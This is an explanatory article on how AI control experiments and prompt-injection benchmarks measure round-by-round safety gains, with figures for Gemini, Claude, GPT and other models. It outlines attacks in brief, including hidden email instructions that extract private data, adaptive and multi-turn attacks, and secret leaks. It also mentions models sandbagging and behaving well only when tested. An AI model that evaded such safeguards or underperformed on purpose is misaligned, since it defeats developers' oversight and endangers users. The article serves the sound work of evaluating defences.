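# Recorded round-by-round gains in AI control experiments: what was measured and what it shows

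## What is an AI control experiment, and what do its scores mean?

An AI control experiment tests whether safeguards can prevent harm even if the AI model inside them is trying to cause it. The experimenters call this model untrusted, meaning that it is capable enough for its developers to want to use it but might act against them. One group of people or programs, the blue team, designs the safeguards. Another, the red team, plays the part of the model and tries to get something harmful past them. The teams take turns, and after each turn the experimenters measure how often the attacks succeed.

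Published safety scores often rise from one turn to the next, sometimes by a great deal. A rise can mean several things, and telling them apart requires careful definitions. What follows reports only outcomes. It does not describe how safeguards or attacks work, or rank changes to control protocols (the sets of safeguards under test).

### Control among other safeguards

Most technical safety work tries to make the model itself better behaved. This aim is usually called alignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Control starts from the possibility that alignment has failed and nobody has noticed. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, works on both. Its goal, stated in *Our Research Agenda*, is AI systems that either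 do not attempt to cause catastrophic events (alignment) or are unable to (control).

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe two successive lines of defence. The first is training, and the second is a set of system-level measures that should limit the damage if training does not work. They take the idea for the second from computer security, where companies protect themselves against untrusted insiders, employees who have a login but whom the company cannot fully vouch for. The company restricts what each login can reach, keeps and audits logs, and watches for odd behaviour. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to do more specialised jobs than human staff, so developers can give each system narrower permissions.

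Control also differs from misuse safeguards, the familiar protections that stop a chatbot from helping someone commit a crime. The adversary in that case is the user, and according to AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, misuse safeguards were not designed to resist deliberate subversion by the model.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which sorts technical safeguards into three groups: techniques for developing safer models, techniques for monitoring and controlling systems while they run, and tools for tracking AI systems and their output in the world, such as watermarks. The second group includes filters on a model's inputs and outputs, monitors that read its written reasoning, human approval of decisions, and sandboxing, which restricts an AI agent's means of acting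 directly on the outside world. None of these works reliably in every setting. Some harms may therefore call for what the report terms defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of safeguards so that one can fail without disaster.

The second report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), instead makes control one of four research areas, alongside risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, and societal resilience. It divides control into two categories. The first is conventional monitoring, which suits almost any AI system and resembles practice in cybersecurity and content moderation. The second is techniques for highly capable systems that may actively undermine attempts to control them. Control experiments belong in the second category, even when the safeguard they test is an ordinary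 monitor, because the experimenters assume the model may act this way.

AISI does not treat control as a permanent solution. It currently believes the methods stop scaling reliably past some level of capability, where the task becomes too hard for human auditors without further scientific progress.

### How an experiment runs

Shah and colleagues use the term "control evaluation" for an extension of misuse red teaming, an older kind of test in which testers pose as malicious users and see how far they get. In a control evaluation, testers instead prompt the model, or train it further, to try to cause harm, and then observe how successful it is. The harm is a proxy, a safe stand-in for what worries the developers.

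AI control experiments usually use one of two kinds of setting. In one, the untrusted model writes solutions to programming problems, and a solution that works may still hide a flaw. In the other, the model carries out multi-step tasks by typing commands at a computer's command line, and it may slip in a harmful one.

Both the attacker and its surroundings are simulated, so how much a score tells us depends on how realistic the simulation is. AISI counts this realism among the field's open problems, and wants test environments that mirror the code and infrastructure of leading AI companies, as well as more realistic attacking models. Some of the testing already involves those companies. *Sub Team Lead*, a job notice for AISI's Control Red Team, mentions partnerships with leading developers to stress-test control measures.

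The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) reports that models can now often detect a test, which makes safety test results less trustworthy because a model may behave well only while it is being tested. Simulating the attacker helps with this because the red team supplies the bad intent, so the experiment does not rely on the model misbehaving of its own accord. The results still depend on the model's effort. A model that quietly underperforms in the attacker's role, which researchers call sandbagging, would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

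A round is one change by one team, followed by a new measurement. Suppose the blue team sets up safeguards, the red team attacks them, and the experimenters record a score. The blue team then studies the attacks that got through and changes the safeguards, and the experimenters measure again, which completes one round. If the red team then reworks its attack and the experimenters measure a third time, that is another round. What a score means depends on which team moved last. A score taken right after the blue team's change, using the old attacks, shows how the new safeguards handle attacks their designers have already seen. An adaptive attacker, meaning one the red team has revised against the current safeguards, may do much better.

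The meaning of a safety score also depends on the rules of the experiment. Shah and colleagues say that the designers of a control evaluation need to justify which models they trust and what they allow each team to do. For tests of misuse safeguards, they favour giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the testers. The same reasoning applies to control. A safety score of 90% is a stronger result against a red team that knows exactly how the safeguards work than against one that has to guess, but the score alone doesn't show which kind of red team was used. Shah and colleagues also warn that stress tests are better at revealing weaknesses than at ruling them out, because the red team may have missed a better method of attack.

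### Safety and usefulness

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that cause the harm in question. The safety score is one minus the attack success rate, unless a study defines it otherwise. If the red team makes 200 attempts and 8 succeed, the attack success rate is 4% and the safety score is 96%.

A safety score of 96% means that 4% of attacks would succeed if the model attacked on every task. It does not mean a 4% chance of disaster, because a control experiment does not measure how often a real model would attack. If a model attacked on one task in a thousand, a 4% attack success rate would mean 4 successful attacks in 100,000 tasks. If it attacked on every task, there would be 4,000. The score also counts successful attacks without weighting them by severity, so when a study groups minor and grave harms together, the same 96% can represent very different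 amounts of harm.

The usefulness score is the share of ordinary tasks that the system still completes with the safeguards in place. A safety score means little without it, because a blue team can stop every attack by blocking everything the model proposes, which also prevents the system from completing any ordinary tasks. Milder versions of this tradeoff are common. A stricter monitor catches more attacks, but it usually also has a higher false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that it flags. Sandboxing limits the harm an agent can do and, as Bengio and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, also limits its ability to accomplish certain tasks directly.

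Suppose a first set of safeguards scores 90% on safety and 85% on usefulness, and a revised set scores 96% and 85%. The revised set is better however the two scores are weighed, because safety rose and usefulness stayed the same. A third set scores 98% on safety and 40% on usefulness. Whether it is better than the second depends on how much harm a successful attack would do and how valuable the lost work was, and the scores don't measure either. Shah and colleagues discuss such trade-offs in terms of a Pareto frontier, the set of options where getting more of one good thing always means giving up some of another. The published safety score can rise because research has pushed the frontier outwards, or because a blue team has moved along it by making the monitor stricter.

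Usefulness needs its own baseline, which is the share of tasks the same model completes with no safeguards. If that share is 60%, a score of 57% is only three percentage points below the baseline.

### Points, proportions and attempts

If the safety score rises from 50% to 96%, the change can correctly be reported as a gain of 46 percentage points, a 92% cut in safeguard failures (successful attacks), or a 12.5-fold fall in the failure rate. If a later round lifts the score from 96% to 98%, it halves the failures, although a gain of only 2 points can make progress look as if it is fading.

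| Change in safety score | Successful attacks per 1,000 attempts | Gain in percentage points | Cut in failures | Fall in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 96% | 500 to 40 | 46 | 92% | 12.5-fold |
| 96% to 98% | 40 to 20 | 2 | 50% | 2-fold |

Whether to describe a gain in points or as a proportional cut depends on what one wants to know. Points measure how much harm is prevented for a given number of attacks. Out of every 1,000 attempts, raising the safety score from 50% to 96% stops 460 that would have succeeded, and raising it from 96% to 98% stops 20. Proportions better show how hard the attacker's job has become. An attacker needs an average of 2 attempts per success at a score of 50%, 25 at 96%, and 50 at 98%. A series can mislead if it switches partway through, reporting the early rounds in points, while the points are large, and the later ones as proportional cuts.

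The 92% figure can also mislead, because it is both the relative fall in failures, from 50% to 4%, and the relative rise in the safety score, from 50% to 96%. The two match only because the starting score is 50%. When the score rises from 96% to 98%, its relative gain is about 2%, but failures fall by 50%.

Results can also differ in what they count as one attack. The *International AI Safety Report* charts success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. The chart shows the share of attacks that succeed within 10 attempts. An attack that works 4% of the time on a single attempt would have a success rate of about 34% by that count, and one that works 2% of the time would have a rate of about 18%, assuming the attempts are independent, which real attempts may well not be. Ten undisturbed attempts may also be more than an attacker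 would get in a control setting. The argument for control, as Shah and colleagues set it out, is that developers would notice harmful output and take corrective action, so a model caught on its third attempt might not get a fourth.

Proportional cuts also sound most impressive when the counts are smallest. In a test of 50 attacks, a rise in the score from 96% to 98% halves the number of successful attacks, but only from two to one.

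## What gains are on record, and how much survives an attacker who adapts?

Three control experiments published in 2025 illustrate the gains on record. On multi-step command-line tasks, new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 58% to 7%. In an experiment on agents doing long tasks, the two best sets of safeguards raised the safety score from 50% to 96% against an attacker that did not change after the defence changed. When the attacker adapted, the score for one set fell to 17%, while the score for the other held up. On software engineering tasks, about 6% of attacks still succeeded after a three-round exercise, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

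The drop from 96% to 17% shows that the first score did not hold against a stronger attacker. Although 17% is well below the starting score of 50%, it does not show that the safeguards did harm. The starting score came from the weaker attacker, and the stronger one would probably have beaten the original setup more often too. Measuring how much of a gain survives requires testing against equally strong attackers before and after the change.

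Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) makes a comparison of that kind in a neighbouring field, prompt injection attacks on Google's Gemini family of AI models. Someone who wants a user's private details might send them an email containing a hidden command, then wait for the user to ask Gemini about the inbox. In a control experiment the adversary is the model rather than an outsider, but the problem of measuring a defence against an adversary who can learn is much the same.

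### Old and new attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 and its successor, Gemini 2.5, on a fixed set of 1,799 old attack prompts. It also ran three adaptive attacks against both models. These are automated procedures that search for a prompt that works against the specific model being tested. The adaptive attacks used two scenarios, labelled A and B in the table below.

| Test | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 | Fall in points | Cut in successful attacks |
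|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,799 old prompts | 92% | 18% | 74 | 80% |
| Scenario A, first attack | 99.8% | 53.6% | 46.2 | 46% |
| Scenario A, second attack | 66.2% | 40.8% | 25.4 | 38% |
| Scenario A, third attack | 74.8% | 4.2% | 70.6 | 94% |
| Scenario B, first attack | 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 | 5% |
| Scenario B, second attack | 96.8% | 59.6% | 37.2 | 38% |
| Scenario B, third attack | 98.6% | 0% | 98.6 | 100% |

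Gemini 2.5 did better in every row, so the improvement was real. Its size depends on the attack, and a real attacker can choose which attack to use. In scenario B, someone who knows only the third attack would fail against Gemini 2.5, while someone who knows the first would succeed about 19 times in 20. Worst-case safety, the score against the strongest attack available, rose from 0% to 5.4% in scenario B and from 0.2% to 46.4% in scenario A.

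Averaging the three attacks would hide this. With the new model, the average success rate in scenario B fell by nearly half, from 98.5% to 51.4%, but most of that fall came from the third attack, which an attacker would stop using.

An attack's past success was also a poor guide to how well it would work against a newer model. The second of the three attacks was the weakest against Gemini 2.0 in both scenarios, but the third was by far the weakest against Gemini 2.5 in both. A team that had kept only the attacks with the best record to save money could easily have dropped a stronger attack and kept a weaker one.

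Google DeepMind concluded that the fixed test alone would have been misleading, because the old prompts made Gemini 2.5 look far more robust than it was against attacks aimed at it. An old prompt tests only whether the new model resists that prompt, while an adaptive attack searches for other wordings that work, which may be quite similar. The company therefore runs its adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

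The two tests differ too much to show what share of the improvement survived an adaptive attacker. Dividing one gain by the other gives 7% in scenario B (5.4 points out of 74) and 62% in scenario A, but the 1,799 prompts covered different tools and types of data from the adaptive attacks, so some of the difference between the gains may come from the tasks. All of these tests also used the Flash models, the faster and cheaper members of the family, without the extra guardrails that Google puts around its products, so an attack on the finished product might well have failed more often.

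### When adapting makes an attack worse

Google DeepMind made 24 comparisons between an adaptive attack and a fixed one, and the adaptive attack matched or beat the fixed one in only 16. An adaptive attacker should never do worse, because it can fall back on the old attack if nothing new works.

An adaptive attack can do worse than one copied from the previous round because "adaptive" only describes what the attacker tries to do. An automated attack has a limited number of tries and a particular way of looking for improvements, and a new defence can disrupt that search as well as block the prompt it produces. A search that starts from scratch and gets stuck may end with a weaker prompt than the one it could have copied. Success rates also vary between runs, so a few of the eight shortfalls could be noise.

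A high score against an adaptive attacker may therefore partly reflect a poor search for attacks, so it gives only an upper limit on worst-case safety. The sensible approach is to run both fixed and adaptive tests and use the more damaging result for each defence. The fixed test gave the more damaging result in eight of the 24 comparisons.

### Attackers with and without a memory

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates the number of tries an attacker gets from what it learns from them, which the Gemini tests combine. In its 21 scenarios, AI models attack other AI models. In most of these, the defender does a routine office job, such as assessing vendors or drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker controls one piece of the text that the defender reads. A program then checks the defender's output for a specific failure, such as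 a security score of 70 or more for a vendor that does not deserve it.

Each contest, or "battle", gives the attacker up to 15 attempts and ends at its first success. The attacker sees its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the scores, while the defender has no memory of earlier attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. The researchers ran five battles for every combination of scenario, attacker and defender, 945 in total.

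On the first attempt, attackers succeeded in 0% of battles against Opus, 0% against GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively. The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, when the researchers stopped because of cost, so an attacker who made more attempts would have succeeded more often.

Those figures alone do not show that adapting helps, because even an attacker that learns nothing is more likely to succeed in 15 attempts than in one. If each attempt against Gemini had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 14% of the time, which is not far from 16.8%. To separate the effect of adapting from that of extra attempts, Jain and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every attacker had 15 attempts but only some could see what had happened before. Those that could won 13 of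 36 battles, while those that couldn't won none of 36.

A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. But the experiment covered only three scenarios, two attacking models and two defending models, with three battles for each combination. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired. Without them, the result is 11 to 0. Zero wins in 36 battles is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, so an attacker without a memory isn't necessarily harmless.

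The attacker's memory helps most when failed attempts have no consequences, as in this benchmark but not in a control setting. In a related test, the researchers let the defender keep the conversation so far, and the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% (from 31 battles in 54 to 17). When they rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a defender with a memory, the rate fell again, to 14.8%. Tailored attackers also did worse than untailored ones in some of Google DeepMind's comparisons. With 54 battles on each side, part of the second fall may be due to chance.

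### How much depends on the choice of attacker

The same benchmark shows that an adaptive test can make a defence look safer than it is if the attacker is weak. As an attacker, Opus won 53 of its 315 battles, Gemini won 38 and GPT-5.4 won only 17. As a defender, Opus lost 14.3% of battles against itself and 2.9% against GPT-5.4, so testing it only against GPT-5.4 would have given a safety score of 97% when 86% was closer to the truth. One possible reason for such gaps is that models, unlike human attackers, are trained to refuse some requests and sometimes won't write attacks. Jain and colleagues list these refusals among the limits of their method.

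Against each defender, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker did, but this took three times as many battles.

An overall rate can also hide a model's weakness in particular scenarios. The researchers repeated two scenarios with more battles because the gaps between Opus and Gemini had looked large the first time. Selecting for large gaps usually exaggerates them, but both held up in the repeat. When a coding assistant had a previous user's secret in its context, Opus gave the secret away in 30 of 60 battles and Gemini in 3. When a reviewer of academic papers read a rebuttal that claimed false authority, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 battles and Opus in none.

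The ranking of the models depends on what counts as a successful attack. The main rule checks particular parts of the defender's output. A broader rule checks the whole output for forbidden text, which raises the number of attacks counted as successful from 108 to 152. Under the broader rule, Opus loses 15.2% of its battles and GPT-5.4 loses 10.8%, which reverses their order. Some of the extra cases are trivial, such as a defender repeating text the attacker supplied. Changing the scoring rule between two rounds could produce an apparent gain of several points with no change in the safeguards.

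The benchmark also records one change of defence. The researchers added a paragraph to the defender's instructions and ran six scenarios with and without it, 540 battles in all. The attacker wrote new attacks each time, so it could adapt to the added paragraph. Its success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. More than half of that drop came from two scenarios, where successes fell from 23 in 90 battles to none. In the scenario with the leaked secret, successes stayed at 18 in 45. In the scenario where the defender had to list action items from a meeting transcript, they fell from 30 in 45 to 23, a drop that could be due to chance. An attacker free to choose its target could therefore still have won about half its battles with the paragraph in place.

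In an open competition on the same platform, all entrants had to use one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and could change only the software around it. On tasks the entrants had not seen, attack success varied by 26.5 percentage points between teams' defences, so a score reported for a model can depend heavily on the software around it. Most teams' defences did not achieve safety by refusing to work, since in a separate check on ordinary requests, the median team's defence gave a helpful answer on the first try 96.6% of the time.

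### Why stored attacks go stale

The 18% that Gemini 2.5 scored on old prompts may not reflect general improvement, since an attack developed against one model may fail on another just because the models differ. Jain and colleagues tested this by replaying the attacks from 62 successful battles, word for word, against all three models. The attacks worked 67.2% of the time against the model they came from and 11.8% of the time against the other two.

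None of the three models had learned from these attacks. If the researchers had treated one of them as the "new version" of another, the fixed test would have shown a large safety gain that came only from switching models. The effect on Google DeepMind's figures was probably smaller, because successive versions of Gemini presumably have more in common than models from rival companies. Its size is hard to guess because attacks transfer very unevenly between models. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

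Nearly a third of the replayed attacks failed even against the original model. The replay used a stricter definition of success, which may explain some of the failures. The rest probably reflect randomness in the model's answers. When a team builds a fixed test from attacks that succeeded once, some of those attacks succeeded by luck, so the success rate will be lower on a second run even if the defenders have changed nothing.

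Fixed tests are still useful because they are inexpensive to run and give every model the same questions. A high success rate for old attacks clearly shows that a model is vulnerable, but a low one is much harder to interpret. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who built a benchmark of 2,679 stored attacks, point to this problem in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* They cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks easily bypassed defences that had reported a success rate of 0%. They expect their benchmark to go out of date and plan to hold a new competition every quarter.

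### Where Gemini stood in 2026

That benchmark came from a public competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran with several leading AI developers, AISI and AISI's American counterpart. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the model both take a harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final message to the user. Attempts succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%).

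The 8.5% and the 94.6% in Google DeepMind's worst case measure different things, so the lower figure isn't necessarily better. The competition's figure is an average over every attempt, by novices as well as experts, and amounts to about one success per 12 attempts. The conditions also differed. Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action they had to cause, which made their job easier than a real attacker's, but they could not have a longer exchange with the model. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout, so the participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

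A later benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), includes three smaller Gemini models without added defences. Attacks succeeded 23.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.2% of the time against the newer Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but the second figure comes from only 94 runs and the difference is too small to mean much. The rate was 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, which is newer still but belongs to Google's cheapest line. The attacks also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed, from 60% to 46%.

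Attack success rates are much lower for Gemini 4. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) gives results on Gray Swan's benchmark for two models released that autumn. Attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and never against Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human competitors, average per attempt (Dziemian and colleagues) | 8.5% |
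| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AI attackers with a memory, within 15 attempts (Jain and colleagues) | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | *INFUSE* | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | *INFUSE* | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | *INFUSE* | 41.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan benchmark (Help Net Security) | 0.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan benchmark (Help Net Security) | 0% |

No single test was used on all the models from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 4, so the results in the table can't be read as a series. Still, the change of test probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 2.5 and 4. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety report on the model, the blogger Zvi rates the model's resistance to injected instructions as world class. He also complains that Google switched between two older models as the baseline so that Argon always came out ahead, though his clearest example concerns flattery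 of users rather than injected instructions.

The Gray Swan benchmark consists of stored attacks, so the 0% is the same type of result as the 18% that Google DeepMind had found misleading in 2025. It shows that Carbon resists attacks people had already devised, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by developing attacks against Carbon itself.

Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker gets more attempts. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), an article on a technology site, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the same benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%. If Argon's 0.7% is a rate per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 10% of the time. The real figure might be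 lower, since the same calculation gives 3% for Opus 5, above the reported 2.0%.

Attacks spread over several turns succeed more often than single prompts against some models and less often against others. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests in which the attacker talks to the model directly, which is a different threat from instructions hidden in data. Against Gemini 3 Pro, single prompts succeeded 18.1% of the time and multi-turn attacks 73.3%. Three small Amazon models showed the opposite pattern. Against Nova Micro, for example, single prompts succeeded 64.9% of the time and multi-turn attacks 30.9%.

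Adam Gavish of Google's AI security team writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem one solves and then leaves behind. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* acknowledges that no detector catches every attempt, and describes further checks outside the model, such as requiring the user to confirm certain high-impact actions. Such checks can make a finished product safer than its model. In one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 in a web browser, also reported by The Space Lab, 3.7% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, and none succeeded in 129 scenarios with the extra safeguards.

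## What happens when attack and defence continue for many rounds?

The comparison between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 covers a single step. Longer records come from language-model training, where people or programs attack a model, researchers retrain it on the attacks that worked, and the cycle repeats. These studies count each attack phase and the retraining after it as one round.

The two best-documented early records, from 2019 and 2021, are dated because their models were tiny by today's standards and their attackers were paid online workers, whereas most recent studies use AI models as attackers. The early studies are still worth studying in detail because the researchers also trained models on examples that nobody had written to fool a model, which shows how much of a gain came from having more data.

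### Three rounds against an offensive-language detector

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a program to detect offensive messages. In each of three rounds, workers wrote 1,000 offensive messages that the program marked as safe, and the researchers then retrained the program on everything collected so far. Workers could score up to five points, with two tries at each. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The share of individual messages that got past the program fell from 74.3% to 31.1% to 18.3%.

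The researchers then had workers continue a short conversation instead of writing a message from scratch, which let them write replies that were offensive only in context. Against the program produced by the third round, the workers' average score went back up to 2.89, and the share of messages that got through rose to 76.8%, higher than in the first round. These figures are inconsistent, since a 76.8% chance on each try should give a score of about 4.7, but by either measure much of the progress disappeared.

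The study also tested each version of the program on messages held back from training. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of offensive messages that the program flags with the share of flagged messages that are offensive. A perfect score is 100.

| Held-out test | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from all three rounds | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |
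| Attacks from round 1 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Attacks from round 2 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Attacks from round 3 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Ordinary offensive messages, program trained without attacks | 83.3 | 85.8 | 88.0 |

Part of the apparent steady progress in the top row comes from how the researchers built the test. Only messages that fooled the current program counted as attacks, so the programs that workers faced in rounds 2 and 3 necessarily missed every attack from their own rounds, which explains the two zeros. The final version has no zero because the test contains no attacks collected against it, so the comparison favours it.

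The separate rows show that the third retraining helped only with attacks from the third round. The program did slightly worse than before on older attacks. The newest attacks also became harder to learn. The program caught 70% of the offensive messages held out from the latest round after the first retraining, 57% after the second and 50% after the third.

On ordinary offensive messages, the program's score fell from 85.3 to 83.7 in the third round. It caught a few more of them, about 275 out of 300 instead of 267, but its false alarms rose from about 59 to 82 in 2,700 harmless messages, which is the familiar tradeoff between safety and usefulness. The program trained on the same number of ordinary examples kept improving on this test, reaching 88.0. Dinan and colleagues suggest that the attack-trained program had become too specialised in attacks.

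### Twenty rounds with three groups of workers

Two years later, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* what would happen if such a process kept going. To make 20 rounds affordable, they chose a narrow task in which a model reads one of ten paragraphs and decides whether a given sentence follows from it. For a paragraph about the physicist Michael Faraday, one worker fooled the model with the true statement "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts."

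Workers wrote 550 sentences a round in each of three conditions. In the first, they wrote ordinary examples with no model to fool. In the second, they tried to fool a model that stayed the same. In the third, they tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Anyone who fooled a model earned a bonus. Other workers checked the answers, and about 7,000 of the 11,000 sentences in each condition passed. A round took about a day, and no worker took part in more than one condition.

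The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the same starting model on the data available after each round, and tested it on about 1,000 questions written by eight expert researchers. The experts tried to make the questions difficult but did not write them to fool any particular model, so the test, unlike the attackers' success rate, is independent of the contest between workers and models.

After the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the best results. Its accuracy rose quickly and then flattened, while data from workers trying to fool a model kept yielding improvements. By round 20, the updated-model condition produced 26% fewer errors than the ordinary data. Its best model answered 84.4% of the questions correctly, which implies about 79% for ordinary data, a gap of five or six percentage points.

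Wallace and colleagues checked the final differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The updated-model condition beat both ordinary data (p < 0.01) and the unchanging-model condition (p < 0.05), and the unchanging-model condition beat ordinary data (p < 0.05). The final models are therefore unlikely to differ only because of which questions the experts happened to write. Each condition ran only once, so the tests can't show whether a new set of workers would produce the same ranking.

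Workers fooled the updated model less often over time, while their success rate against the unchanging model stayed roughly constant, apart from variation between workers. If workers in general had grown tired or careless over the 20 rounds, they should have fooled the unchanging model less often too. Few attack-and-defence records include such a control, and without one a falling attack success rate could come from weaker attackers as easily as from a better defence.

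The researchers stopped at round 20 because scores on their validation data, the examples set aside to monitor progress, had begun to level off. The best model, trained on about 700 examples for each paragraph, still made more than twice as many errors as humans, who answered 93.2% of the expert questions correctly. Progress can therefore level off well below the best possible score. We also can't tell from a record that ends at a plateau whether a different kind of attack would have restarted the gains, as the switch to conversations restarted the workers' successes in 2019.

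Two further tests show the limits of the 26% result. When the researchers trained a newer model on the same data, the three conditions ranked in the same order, but the gap shrank. Accuracy was 83.1% with ordinary data and 85.8% with data from the updated-model condition, which is 16% fewer errors. On two existing datasets that did not use the ten paragraphs, all three conditions did about as well as the starting model. Twenty rounds had improved the model's performance on these ten paragraphs but had not made it noticeably better at the task in general.

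Examples from the updated-model condition also cost about twice as much each, because workers took longer to write and check them. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value, because adding more ordinary examples helped little after the first rounds.

### What a record of two or three rounds can miss

If the 2021 study had stopped after three rounds, its results would have supported the opposite conclusion, that workers should write ordinary examples and that having them try to fool a model is a waste of money. An earlier study by Kaushik and colleagues compared a single round of each approach and found that the adversarial examples improved accuracy only on adversarial tests. The two results are compatible. Small sets of varied and difficult examples may be hard to learn from, so that they help only once there are enough of them.

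A ranking of two defences after two or three rounds of a control experiment may therefore not be final. The defence that is behind after round 3 could gain more from further attacks. The 2021 study is only one case, though, and it compared ways of collecting training data. It shows that an early order can reverse, but not how often that happens with safeguards around an AI agent, which a blue team can change without retraining anything.

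Attackers can succeed less often without the defence doing better on independent tests. In the 2019 study, the workers' average score dropped by more than a third between the second and third rounds, while the detector got worse at ordinary offensive messages. In the 2021 study, both measures improved on the ten paragraphs, but the outside datasets showed no improvement. Testing whether a defence has improved more broadly requires material that neither team produced.

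### Gains per round in 2026

Records with several rounds became common in 2026 because AI models now do most of the attacking and a round no longer requires hundreds of paid workers. Most of these records are short, and most show large early gains followed by small ones.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran three cycles in which an attacking model and a defending chatbot took turns to learn. They tested the defender on five types of attack not used in its training, with a harm score from 0 to 1 that also reflects how convincing and specific a harmful answer is. The mean score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, then 0.162, then 0.115. The researchers read this as diminishing returns, and the absolute gains did shrink quickly. However, the cycles cut the remaining score by 43%, 40% and 29%, so the second was proportionally almost as effective as the first. Three cycles are too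 few to tell where the score would have ended up.

The attacker's results in the same experiment depend even more on the measure. Its plain success rate rose from 51% to 62% to 76%, but the harmful answers it obtained became much less convincing, and its harm score fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22. Markasserithodi and colleagues also found that the defender was less useful after the first cycle. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but its score on a test of general ability dropped from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, and it answered only 44% of 250 harmless requests that superficially resembled harmful ones.

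*EvoDefense* (2026) reports attack success rates after 1, 2, 5 and 10 rounds of defence. For most models, the defence improved most between the first and second rounds. For example, the success rate of one attack on a small Qwen model fell from 8.1% to 2.8%. After that, the rates levelled off or fluctuated. Another attack on the same model succeeded 4.4% of the time after two rounds and 6.6% after five.

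In *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026), the defence is a guardrail, a program that approves or rejects an AI agent's actions. The attacker and the guardrail each had four updates, and the researchers tested every version of one against every version of the other. Averaged over all the attackers, the attack success rate fell from 51.0% to 36.5% with the guardrail's first update and to 32.7% with its second. It then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%.

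In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) report the longest of these series with figures for both sides. They trained an AI agent to resist prompt injection and measured attack success over ten rounds, numbered 0 to 9. When both sides adapted, attack success fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. When the attacks stayed fixed, it fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, then gradually to zero. When only the attacker could learn, it rose from 27.3% to 66.2%.

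| Record | Starting score | Gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| Markasserithodi and colleagues, mean harm score | 0.479 | 0.207, then 0.110, then 0.047 |
| *EvoDefense*, one attack on a Qwen model | 8.1% after round 1 | 5.3 points in round 2 |
| Man and colleagues, attack success on training tasks | 51.0% | 14.5 points, then 3.8, then no further gain |
| Yang and colleagues, fixed attacks | 40.4% | 12 points on average for three rounds, then 0.75 for six |
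| Yang and colleagues, both sides adapting | 29.4% | 2.9 points on average for nine rounds |

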